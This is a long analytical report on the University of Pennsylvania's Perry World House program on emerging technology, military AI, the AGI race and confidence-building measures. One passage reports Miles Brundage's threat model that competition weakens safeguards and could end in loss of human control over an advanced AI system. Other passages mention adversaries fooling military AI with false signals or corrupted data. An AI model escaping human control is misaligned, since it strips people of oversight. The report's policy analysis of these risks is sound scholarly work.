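# Perry World House's research on emerging technology and global order

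## What is the research theme, and who carries it out?

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's center for global policy. It opened in Philadelphia in September 2016, after a gift from Lisa Perry and Richard Perry, a university trustee, made its building possible. It aims to bring academic knowledge to policymakers, mostly by hosting meetings on campus where scholars, officials, diplomats and company representatives debate and contribute papers. It also runs programs for students.

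Perry World House's *2016-17 Annual Report* (2017) describes the center's first two research themes. Global Shifts dealt with urbanization, migration and demography. The other, led by law professor William Burke-White and political scientist Michael Horowitz, was "The Future of the Global Order: Power, Technology, and Governance". The global order is the distribution of power among states, together with the rules and institutions through which they deal with one another. Burke-White and Horowitz wanted to know how changes in the balance of power, new technologies and governing institutions would each affect cooperation between countries. Their early examples were the role of trading algorithms in the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in US share prices, and the spread of drones and military robots.

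A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, has uses across most of an economy and a military, unlike a torpedo, which has only one use. One of the center's standing research questions is now how such technologies affect economic and military power.

### Technology as one strand of the theme

Technology was only ever part of the theme. Perry World House's *Past Global Order Workshops and Colloquia* has 21 entries from October 2016 to April 2023, and only six are mainly about technology, even counting two on space. The others cover subjects such as North Korea, pandemics, post-socialist economies, the United Nations and the war in Ukraine. The table lists the six, along with three annual colloquia that help show how the theme was changing.

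| Date | Event | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 23, 2017 | Workshop: Emerging Technologies and Global Politics | Automation and the world economy, cyberwarfare, AI in national security |
| September 25–26, 2017 | Inaugural colloquium: Future of the Global Order | Populism, nationalism, retrenchment |
| September 23–24, 2019 | Colloquium: How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order | AI, robotics and quantum computing in security, governance and human rights |
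| October 29, 2019 | Workshop: Cyberspace and Geopolitics | Cyber norms and the processes that promote them |
| November 21–22, 2019 | Workshop: Autocrats' Tech Assault and Democracy's Response | Technologies that strengthen autocracies |
| May 26–27, 2021 | Workshop: The New Space Age | Military and commercial uses of space, space law |
| September 27–28, 2021 | Colloquium: How to See the Future | Forecasting methods for policymakers |
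| March 21, 2022 | Workshop: Challenges and Opportunities at the Dawn of the New Space Age | The space economy, debris, competition |
| September 13–14, 2022 | Colloquium: A Fracturing World | Supply chains, digital currencies, labor, the internet |

The questions on the program of the September 2017 colloquium were mostly about whether alliances and institutions could survive a wave of nationalism, even though its title included the word "technology." The center's technology meetings were concentrated in the fall of 2019, when it held three within nine weeks. One dealt with cyber norms, which are shared expectations, mostly not legally binding, about what states should not do in cyberspace.

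After the pandemic arrived, the 2020 colloquium focused on the United Nations and the coronavirus. Later colloquia returned to technology, but more narrowly. The one on forecasting was about a method for anticipating world events, and the one on globalization treated digital currencies and the internet as parts of the larger question of whether the world was deglobalizing.

Alongside the conferences, Horowitz was building something more durable. In the center's 2019–2020 annual report, Perry World House (2020) announced a new program on how emerging technologies shape global politics. This appears to be the origin of what is now the Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project. On the page for Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, the center lists four research areas:

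- what makes the public and national security elites willing to adopt new technologies;
- how those technologies affect deterrence and strategic stability;
- whether confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as sharing information or agreeing on conduct, can lower the risk of accidental conflict;
- how general-purpose technologies affect economic and military power.

This agenda is more focused than any the theme has had before, and it closely resembles the research interests of the man who runs it.

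### The reorganization of 2024

The global order theme no longer exists under that name. Perry World House's *Year in Review* (2024) announced four "pillars" that would start that fall: climate change, democracy, security, and human rights and global justice. Perry World House's *Year in Review* (2025) describes the pillars as replacing Global Order and Global Shifts, and dates the change to summer 2024. In a July letter to colleagues, *Recent Work on Emerging Technologies and Global Politics*, Horowitz (2025) also dates the change to summer 2024.

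The leaders gave several reasons. The 2025 account describes honing the research agenda and building on success. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher who was then interim director, wrote that each pillar matched existing expertise and connected the center to the university's strategic plan. Marie Harf, the executive director, called the four areas the biggest threats to global stability. In giving these reasons, the leaders did not mention technology or conclude that the old theme was exhausted.

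The new structure also reflected earlier changes. By the time of its *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2022), Perry World House had replaced demography with climate change in the title of Global Shifts and was preparing a separate human rights program.

Horowitz was still on leave at the Pentagon while Harf and her colleagues worked out the pillars. He returned in August 2024 and took charge of the security pillar, which Perry World House says then redoubled its work on emerging technologies. The center now calls security its "oldest and most established area of work", though neither of its founding themes had that name. People at the center most likely regard security as the successor to the global order theme. In the letter, Horowitz wrote that technology remained a core interest "not just in our Security pillar, but beyond." An April 2025 workshop on AI governance, held with Penn's business,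 engineering and law schools, fits that description.

In 2025 the center thanked a donor for supporting the technology project's "launch", five years after the 2020 announcement and well after the project's first publications. The gift probably paid for a restart once Horowitz was back.

The center has kept this structure through 2026 while adding projects. In May, its website listed five projects alongside the four programs. By late October, the menu on its page *Michael C. Horowitz Podcast Appearances* listed twelve projects, including the existing Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project and a second technology project added since May, Technology for America.

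### How the work is made

A typical colloquium follows a two-day format that the center calls its signature model. Staff commission short papers beforehand, which the center calls "thought pieces". On the first day, scholars present their work to an invited group, and people with recent government experience comment on it. On the second day, well-known guests speak in public. A report follows, usually with the thought pieces.

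At the 2019 colloquium on AI, Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, and Missy Cummings of Duke University began the closed day with a briefing on the state of the technology. Panels on security, governance and human rights followed. The next day's speakers included former cabinet members John Kerry and Ash Carter, Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, and the chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit. Staff also surveyed the participants and, in February 2020, released Perry World House's *2019 Global Order Colloquium Report* (2020). The report draws on the discussions, the survey and further analysis, and ends with recommendations for policy and research.

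Some of these products are better evidence of the center's views than others. A keynote speech is evidence of little beyond whom the center invited, and a thought piece gives its author's views. The conference report is closer to an institutional view, especially in its recommendations, but the staff who write it are summarizing a private conversation that outsiders cannot check. A survey of participants measures the opinions of people the center chose. White papers by the center's own researchers are better evidence than any of these. For example, four staff members wrote *Keeping Score*, a 2021 proposal for forecasting world events, and the center released it.

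Eight of the eleven outputs on the project's page, though, appeared with outside publishers, including the journals *Orbis*, *Survival* and the *Texas National Security Review*. An outside editor judged those pieces worth printing, a check that in-house reports lack. But an article in *Survival* does not commit Perry World House to its views, and the three on the list are by Elina Noor, Amandeep Singh Gill and Andrew Imbrie, none of whom was on the center's staff. The cyber norms paper, by Wyatt Hoffman, Duncan Hollis and Christian Ruhl, is harder to attribute to one institution. It draws on the October 2019 workshop and was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that had co-sponsored the workshop.

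Horowitz's own writing is the hardest to separate from the center's views. His July 2025 letter, signed as faculty director, promoted four new articles, all coauthored and published in outside outlets. Formally, the articles express their authors' opinions, but in practice nearly everything the center says about military technology comes from Horowitz and his coauthors.

### The people

Burke-White, the founding director, had worked on the State Department's policy planning staff from 2009 to 2011 and studied how rising powers change international law. Horowitz, the associate director, had studied how military innovations spread, the subject of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Perry World House (2019) named him interim director in July 2019, when Burke-White left for a sabbatical at the Brookings Institution. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2020), Penn's student newspaper, reported that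 he was appointed permanent director in February 2020. He took up the post that July.

Horowitz held it for less than two years before leaving for government. On April 7, 2022, Perry World House (2022) announced that he would lead the Pentagon's new Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy, which shapes defense policy on technologies such as AI. In 2023 he moved up to deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House director returns to Penn following U.S. Department of Defense* (2024). His official biography, Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*, lists only the second title, for all of 2022 to 2024.

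LaShawn Jefferson, who had been the executive director, ran the center in Horowitz's absence with the help of a faculty council. Weisberg became interim director in September 2023, and Harf arrived as executive director the following February. Horowitz resumed the directorship on August 14, 2024. Any work he did on military AI during those two years was as a government official on leave from the center, which matters for judging influence.

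The research staff on technology was tiny. Lauren Kahn joined in the summer of 2019 as a one-year research fellow, after finishing a degree in international relations at Penn, and stayed longer. Ruhl joined that same summer to coordinate the global order theme and was its program manager by 2020. Julia Ciocca was also a research fellow by then. Eight of the project's eleven listed outputs have at least one of Kahn, Ruhl, Ciocca and Horowitz as an author or chair. The other three are the *Survival* articles.

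In May 2026, Perry World House's *Staff* page listed none of the three juniors. It had Horowitz, Harf and Weisberg at the top and a programs team under Lauren Anderson. Kahn had moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology by 2025, but the collaboration continued, and she is a coauthor of all four articles in Horowitz's letter.

Visiting fellows bring government experience more than research capacity. In the first year they stayed for between a week and a semester. Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, led the 2019 cyber workshop as a visiting scholar. The fellows for 2024–25 included Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had been the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and Aditi Kumar, formerly second in command at its Defense Innovation Unit. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, began as a visitor who co-taught a law course,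 according to Perry World House's *2018–2019 Annual Report* (2019). By 2020 he was a professor of practice at Penn, and he now leads the human rights pillar with the political scientist Beth Simmons. The fellows come largely from Washington, and those who work on technology come especially from the Pentagon.

### The money

The Perrys' gift established the center, and they have stayed involved. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, has been the steadiest institutional funder. It awarded a second two-year grant in 2019–20 and a fourth grant in 2023–24. Its grants pay largely for workshops that connect scholars with policymakers. The topics the center listed for 2024–25 were Indo-Pacific and maritime security, media and democracy, migration, and climate and food. Technology has not been prominent in the workshops lately.

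Other donors have funded work on technology and forecasting more directly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, supported the *Keeping Score* report and further forecasting research, as Perry World House disclosed in *Connect, Connecting, Connected* (2021). Ted Schlein, a Penn alumnus, gave $250,000 for the emerging-technology work in 2024–25. Microsoft co-sponsored the 2019 workshop on cyber norms, a subject in which software companies have a stake.

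In February 2026, Harf and Horowitz were preparing for the center's tenth anniversary, with a conference and gala set for November 11–12. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House set to commemorate 10th anniversary this fall* (2026), the plans included a review of how accurate the center's past conferences, reports and predictions had been.

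## How does the program think technology shifts power between states?

The program's researchers think that using a technology well does more for a country's power than inventing it. They see AI as a general-purpose, enabling technology, not a weapon. Companies in many countries build it because they can sell it, so a new method rarely stays with its inventor for long, and the advantage goes to the states and militaries that can put it to use. The researchers call the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and armed forces "diffusion."

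In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz drew on older ways of fighting to argue that a military needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Together these make up the military's adoption capacity. An expensive innovation that fits existing routines mostly helps militaries that are already rich, while one that upsets routines and careers gives their rivals an opening, because it is hard to make the case for change inside a military that believes it is already ahead.

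### The aircraft carrier

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier to show how a navy's commitment to the ships it already knows can keep it from making full use of a new one. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. No navy was better with battleships, and British officers saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for them. The US and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield whose planes could attack on their own, and they transformed naval warfare with it. Money doesn't explain the difference, since Britain had built the first carrier.

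Aircraft carriers remained hard to copy even after everyone knew what they were for. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to get good at them. Launching and recovering planes at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet takes skills that a country can't simply buy.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz conceded in the 2018 essay that arguments about an organization's culture risk circularity, because it is hard to tell whether a military can adopt something until it has tried. Critics also disputed how he measured flexibility in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security. Horowitz had used the age of terrorist groups as the measure when explaining which ones took up suicide bombing, but the critics thought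 size was better. Forecasting which militaries will absorb AI requires choosing a measure like these first.

### Two futures for military AI

In the 2018 essay, Horowitz considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. These systems could steer vehicles, help commanders manage a battle or interpret information. Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video, used much the same image recognition as software that tags vacation photos.

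Cost would largely determine how fast such tools spread. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, but the trained algorithm is software. Horowitz gave the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone flown by a remote pilot. A version that flew itself would look the same from the outside.

He described two possible futures. In one, the military uses of AI stay close to commercial products. They spread quickly, and the first country to develop them doesn't stay ahead for long. Competition then looks less like the space race, which two governments ran, and more like the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when many countries competed. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, would have good reason to take part. If nobody can hold a lead in quality, militaries may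 go back to competing on numbers, with swarms of cheap drones threatening small fleets of expensive aircraft.

In the other future, the most valuable systems have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole military operation might be an example. Such systems would be hard to copy, so the United States, China and perhaps Russia would move further ahead of other countries. High computing costs would have the same effect.

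Horowitz thought organization would matter in both cases. The Pentagon accepted Project Maven easily because analyzing video faster threatened nobody's career, but swarms are harder to accept because they threaten the standing of fighter pilots. He pointed out that the US Navy had passed over an armed drone based on the experimental X-47B and bought a refueling drone to support its piloted jets. He worried that the United States would end up like the Royal Navy, inventing the technology and then losing to whoever used it better.

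Horowitz gave only one paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the center now uses for a model that equals or beats human experts across a broad range of tasks and can improve itself. He said that being first would matter only if the winner could lock in its lead before others caught up, and that this seemed unlikely. In another essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he was more definite about AI in general, writing that its general-purpose character would limit first-mover advantages in most areas. Much of the later disagreement is about whether AGI would be an exception.

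### What the 2019 colloquium made of it

Perry World House's *How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order* (2019) reports that the colloquium's opening panel was skeptical about AI. Panelists thought it performed badly under high uncertainty, and several participants concluded that it was further from being ready for war or medicine than its developers wanted customers to think. Cummings, the Duke engineer, urged governments to learn to detect inflated claims. Otherwise, the report warns, states might spend heavily on immature products and frighten each other in the process.

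The panel's technical judgments describe the AI systems of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and are too old to show what AI can do today. The worry about states misjudging each other does not depend on how good the technology is, and it came up again in 2025.

The panel on international security was divided over whether military AI would bring evolutionary or revolutionary change. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came close to the revolutionary view. He wrote that AI might take over basic mental tasks, as industrial machines had taken over much physical labor, and speed up battle beyond what human decision-makers could follow. Other panelists were more concerned with risks and obstacles. Erik Lin-Greenberg, then at Perry World House, thought allies would struggle to share and combine the data that AI needs. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University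 stressed how easily an adversary could fool these systems.

Several panelists wanted to pursue the technology anyway, because nobody could be sure what adversaries intended. Another suggestion was to compete on organization, by building forces that combine people and machines better than anyone else's. One participant, speaking of the contest with China over basic AI technology, said, "Sometimes it's okay to be number two." That is sound advice in Horowitz's scenario where the technology spreads fast, because a close follower with a better organization loses little by arriving second, but it is poor advice if the key systems are hard to copy.

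### The 2025 case against racing to AGI

The argument had changed little by October 2025, although the technology had changed a great deal. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, a summary of that month's conference written for the center, Henry and Shattuck wrote that leadership in AI depends less and less on algorithms and more on compute, energy, data, robotics and talent. The United States was ahead in frontier models, computing infrastructure and investment, but its weak points included a narrow supply chain for chips and a growing need for electricity.

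Panelists agreed that the likely winner would be the country that spreads AI best through its economy and government. They thought China was ahead on this measure, with higher public trust in AI, more widespread digital services and a state that pushes ministries and industry to adopt it. They also criticized talk of an "AGI race" because its timelines and metrics kept shifting and nobody had said what winning would mean. Several speakers thought companies and investors stood to gain from the rhetoric, as they had with cyber a decade earlier.

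The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the race that the panelists preferred. Henry and Shattuck support the claim about China's lead in adoption with four newspaper and magazine articles, three of them from 2017, 2018 and 2021, before the current generation of AI products. They suggest replacing talk of an AGI race with measures of computing operations for training, secured energy and access to critical minerals. These are all inputs for building and running AI, and none would show whether a hospital or an army was using it well. Their conclusion also calls for "diffusion scorecards", which suggests they knew these measures were incomplete.

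Conference participants expected AGI to arrive gradually and reinforce existing power relations. Henry and Shattuck add that the hype may give way to politics and warfare as usual, citing, among other sources, "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", an essay by Horowitz and Kahn that *Foreign Affairs* had published ten days before the conference. The participants' view of AGI was therefore close to what Horowitz, the center's director, was already arguing in public.

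The center soon turned the argument into a program. On December 10, Perry World House (2025) announced Technology for America, a project with Penn's business and engineering schools and its Washington office. Horowitz leads it with Plumb and Dave Vorland, a former Pentagon official for space and missile defense policy. It holds monthly seminars and dinners to devise policies that would speed up technology development and adoption in the United States. On the project's page, *Technology for America*, the center says that the country still leads in innovation but needs a broader policy agenda to keep its edge over China. Because the project assumes that American leadership is worth keeping, its output will be better evidence of what the center recommends than of whether the diffusion argument is right.

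### The case that the race itself is the danger

A month before the conference, the center and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of papers they had commissioned from RAND staff and from outside the program. The contributors disagree with one another, and some disagree with the program. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter is about arms control, and the other four are about whether AGI, or the race to build it, makes war more likely.

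Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is the program's sharpest opponent. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He argues that developers know how to make these systems smarter but don't yet know how to control them reliably, and that competition leaves little time to learn. By 2025, companies were reporting external tests that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if rivals do.

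Brundage thinks that a crisis is the likely result, and he describes four kinds:

- a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene;
- a preemptive attack on a country that seems close to an overwhelming lead;
- a biological attack or cyberattack that AI has made easier;
- a loss of human control over an advanced system.

His remedy is a set of minimum safety and security standards. Inspectors would check compliance, partly by tracking chips, and countries that refused could lose access to advanced hardware.

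Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that a state needs money and the right organization to adopt a new technology. Brundage directly challenges this by arguing that a capable AI can substitute for both, giving a small group the expertise and research capacity that once took a state program. The theory may also not help much with the speed of AI competition, since it was built on navies that took decades to master the aircraft carrier. The Cold War rivals had years to work out deterrence and hotlines, while an AI lead might change hands in weeks or months.

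Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, instead thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got. She bases this on the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes others feel less safe, so they arm too. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't count algorithms as they count missiles. Horowitz made the same point in 2018, when he contrasted AI with the construction of an aircraft carrier. A quick and fairly open move to AGI would shorten the uncertain period. Kreps suggests that governments could then use AGI to simulate crises, such as the effects of a blockade inside the target country, and so misread each other less.

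Kreps and Brundage therefore give opposite advice about speed. Kreps's case depends on her stated assumption that governments and companies will be able to see roughly how far their rivals have progressed. If racing makes everyone more secretive, going faster brings the risks Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps wants. She admits that China might prefer secrecy but answers that even rivals have reasons to avoid a catastrophic misjudgment. That seems optimistic, given that her argument starts from states assuming the worst.

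### Would AGI upset nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI will not eliminate this capability. To eliminate it, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, randomize its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea.

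Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is minuscule beside those of its rivals but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made the United States or China vastly richer, neither could safely invade a nuclear-armed state. Fearon concludes that fear of another country getting AGI first does not justify panic or preemptive attack. He worries more about individuals and small groups getting access to weapons of mass destruction, and about propaganda that destroys trust.

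Henry and Shattuck cite Fearon's chapter when they say that AI will not negate second-strike capability, so the program has adopted his conclusion. But if a huge economic lead can't be turned into conquest of a nuclear state, neither can a lead in adopting AI, which makes the adoption race the program emphasizes less decisive than it sounds. Diffusion would still matter for prosperity and for wars against weaker opponents. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his chapter doesn't answer Brundage's fear about losing control.

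Karl Mueller of RAND focuses on what leaders believe AGI can do rather than what it can actually do. A state that expects to lose the AGI race badly might attack its rival's data centers, networks or researchers, even if it is wrong. Mueller groups the ways to prevent this into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, since a country can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm. Sabotage and cyberattacks are the hardest to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller advises leading countries not to oversell AGI to insecure rivals. He also notes that China might be happy to let the United States develop AGI first and then use the results better, which is close to what the program's theory would predict.

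In Brundage's account, the nuclear danger also comes from belief, because a government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might strike first, even on incomplete information. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely because the consequences would be so severe, but he accepts that mutual fear in a crisis could be dangerous. They disagree mostly about how leaders behave under pressure, which better engineering estimates wouldn't settle.

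Horowitz's own view became more qualified in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which argues that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it. In a May 2026 interview with Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that AI in nuclear systems could be destabilizing early on and more stabilizing later. He worries most about nuclear states that doubt their ability to retaliate. A government that expects an enemy fighting at machine speed to destroy its leadership might prepare to launch on warning, or let commanders launch without further orders. North Korea is the obvious example. Horowitz allowed that Russia and China might come to feel the same way about the United States if its AI-enabled conventional forces became good enough. AI could therefore make a nuclear crisis more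 dangerous even if it never makes a disarming strike possible.

Even so, he said in the same interview that the Pentagon was moving too slowly far more often than too quickly, and that it was time to "hit the accelerator" on uses that had proved effective. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States stop treating the race as something to win, make its AI industry harder to cripple, and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries build.

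### Where the arguments strain

The 2025 conference found the United States ahead in compute and China ahead in adoption. In 2018 Horowitz stressed that running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than creating it. That is true of a single copy, but a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces has to run a great many copies. A shortage of chips could therefore hold China back in adoption, where the conference thought it was strongest.

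Horowitz's theory can account for part of Brundage's objection. If a capable AI lets a small group attack without much money or a trained organization, both of the theory's barriers to adoption are low, so it predicts that the AI will spread very fast, to small groups as well as states. Brundage and Fearon both fear this outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the conference's expectation that warfare will continue as usual.

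Much depends on timing, because a military with a decade or more to reorganize is in a very different position from one with two years. Brundage's forecast runs to the end of 2027, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s.

Fearon's answer to the threat of a cyberattack on nuclear command systems works only if nuclear states isolate those systems, and he wrote that the threat of AGI would make it sensible to isolate them much more rigorously. In his Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz gave a reason to doubt that the isolation can be complete. Nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors as conventional forces, and militaries are already adding AI to those sensors. A state could keep AI out of the launch decision and still act on a warning that AI had helped to produce.

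## What does it propose on military AI, autonomy and cyber, and has it had influence?

Most of the program's proposals on military AI start from the risk of accidents. When a pilot strays across a border or a ship's crew misreads a radar screen, the government responsible can blame human error, and relations usually recover. In *When AI Is in Control, Who's to Blame for Military Accidents?* (2020), which Perry World House lists among its technology project's outputs, Julia Ciocca and Lauren Kahn argued that countries may not settle future accidents as easily, because machines will make more of the decisions. A government can still blame its software, but it will struggle to prove the fault to a rival that can't inspect the code.

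AI also leaves less time to work out what happened. According to Henry and Shattuck, adversaries may read automation as a sign of overwhelming resolve, or of weak resolve because fewer troops are at risk. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues also raise automation bias, in which people trust a computer's answer and stop looking for mistakes.

In a 2021 article for *The Washington Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn described three ways that military AI could lead to an unwanted conflict. A system might malfunction. Leaders or operators might use a working system badly and worsen a tense situation. Or uncertainty about how algorithms will behave might keep states from signaling their intentions clearly. Better testing helps mainly with malfunctions, so the program has put much of its effort into communication between rivals.

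### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival or agreeing on safe conduct, require less of states than arms control, which requires them to give up a weapon or a use of it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement regulated dangerous maneuvers, gave the two navies ways to communicate about their movements and committed them to regular consultations.

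In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed borrowing from these confidence-building measures but warned that they were unlikely to work today unless governments adapted them. They reasoned that states have too little combat experience with AI to know how it changes the unwritten rules of war, and that talking to each other could help them learn faster. In *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) recommended the idea to the incoming administration.

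*AI and International Stability* (2021) contains the fullest set of proposals. Horowitz wrote it with Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), not for Perry World House. They offered their ideas for further study and did not endorse any particular one. Horowitz's 2026 article on strategic stability develops two more specific proposals, an agreement on autonomous incidents and a pledge on nuclear launch. The table combines proposals from both works.

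| Measure | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Track II dialogues | Academics from rival countries compare views | They can't commit their governments to anything |
| Military-to-military talks | Officers ask about each other's autonomous systems | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Governments agree on nonbinding principles | Talks may splinter into rival forums, and countries that comply lose out if others cheat |
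| Public support for testing | Leaders stress the need to test AI and promote common standards | Too much emphasis on it might discourage experiments |
| Markings and off-limits areas | Militaries label autonomous vehicles and keep them out of agreed places | Nobody can confirm a vehicle's autonomy by looking at it |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | States share information about autonomous systems in the field | It may reveal capabilities, and it works best in peacetime |
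| Human control of nuclear launch | States promise to keep a person in the launch decision | States that doubt their ability to retaliate have the least reason to sign |

The program prefers these measures to a treaty partly because AI, unlike a missile, is not a single object that inspectors can count. Henry and Shattuck add that the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently that universal treaties are nearly impossible. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that a total ban on military AI is unworkable but argues that states could prohibit some uses if they knew exactly what was banned and could verify compliance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a promise never to automate nuclear launch also prohibits one use.

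### An incident between two navies

Suppose one navy's uncrewed patrol boat turns across the bow of another navy's destroyer in disputed waters. The boat has lost its radio link, so its owners can't recall it. The destroyer's captain has perhaps a minute to decide whether the boat is broken, is following a rule that nobody meant for this situation, or is acting on orders. Without an agreement, the captain can judge only by the boat's behavior and may fire. If the boat's owners then say the software failed, the other government has reason to doubt them, because a country that had ordered the maneuver would say the same.

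If the two countries had an autonomous incidents agreement, the owners would have told the other navy that they were using autonomous boats in the area. If they had also adopted markings and rules of the road, the captain would recognize the boat as autonomous and know how far away it was supposed to stay. The captain could turn away and ask about it through an agreed channel, and the owners could report the lost link within minutes. The owners' explanation would be easier to believe because they had described the boats before anything went wrong, though none of this would prove that the boat had malfunctioned.

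In practice, the two navies might disclose very little. Horowitz concedes that information about a system could help a rival improve its own. He thinks it would be easiest to start with technology that makes AI safer without making it more capable, similar to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. He adds that nobody yet knows how this would work technically.

Past agreements offer modest grounds for hope. Horowitz says the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The CNAS paper notes that agreements between India and China failed to prevent their 2020 border clashes but probably reduced the death toll, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms.

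An agreement of this kind also does little to prevent the malfunction itself, because a hotline between two navies doesn't change how either one buys software. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how software contributed to military accidents, including the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the USS *John S. McCain*'s collision in 2017. It attributes these accidents partly to how militaries buy software, since they often leave development to contractors and give users little say.

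### From shared standards to narrow promises

The 2019 colloquium had put more emphasis on technical standards. In its report, Perry World House recommended that governments agree on common terms and data formats for civilian and military AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who had chaired United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, offered civil aviation as a model, because airlines and countries compete fiercely while following shared safety rules. Shawn Steene of the Pentagon expected countries to share sensitive military data only within "trust networks" of close partners. Such standards would help allies fight together but would do much less to help rivals interpret an accident.

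The October 2025 conference dealt more directly with rivals. Participants wanted narrow commitments about particular uses of AI, with some way of checking them. Henry and Shattuck list three examples:

- keeping AI out of nuclear command and control;
- not attacking AI infrastructure in peacetime;
- limiting large-scale tampering with AI models and data.

They also propose that allies test one another's military AI continuously, just as they already hold joint exercises. Members of NATO, AUKUS (Australia, Britain and the United States) or the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) could build shared test sites and try to fool each other's systems with false signals or corrupted data. Other countries could use common categories for reporting incidents, to learn from each other's near misses without revealing how their systems work.

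Henry and Shattuck write that nuclear systems must remain "AI-free zones", but in their conclusion they call only for a ban on automating launch. Horowitz (2026) also proposes the narrower ban, under which a country could use AI for early warning as long as a person made the launch decision. Kahn had already discussed confidence-building measures for AI and nuclear weapons in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (2022).

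The narrower promise is easier to accept, but it leaves a danger that Horowitz himself describes. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false. An officer who trusted an AI system more than Petrov trusted that computer might pass on a false warning without anyone breaking the promise. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, so even rivals can accept the principle. Checking compliance would be much harder, because these systems are among those that governments guard most closely.

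In "Competition and Collusion", a chapter in the 2025 volume with RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the AI race can itself motivate governance. Brundage's chapter in the same volume shows how rivalry can produce a common interest. He writes that the United States and China both want to stop terrorists and smaller states from stealing the most capable models, so they might agree on minimum security for those models even while each tries to stay ahead.

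Henry and Shattuck draw on Vaynman and Volpe to argue that negotiators need to include companies and civilian officials from the beginning, because companies develop the leading models and most military uses resemble civilian ones. That resemblance also makes promises harder to verify. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a data center was doing civilian or military work, though he thinks hardware and software checks might eventually help. He sees confidence-building measures as an early step toward inspections and later as a supplement to them, whereas the conference treated these measures as the main approach.

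The program has been less clear about who gets to write the rules. In 2019, Elina Noor of Malaysia's Institute of Strategic and International Studies pointed to Southeast Asia's fast-growing population of internet users and argued that effective governance would need to include regions that had historically had little say. Gill, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, thought states would eventually need binding norms. By October 2025 he was the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and in his keynote that month he discussed how the UN could serve as a hub for all countries to benefit from AI (Perry World House, 2025).

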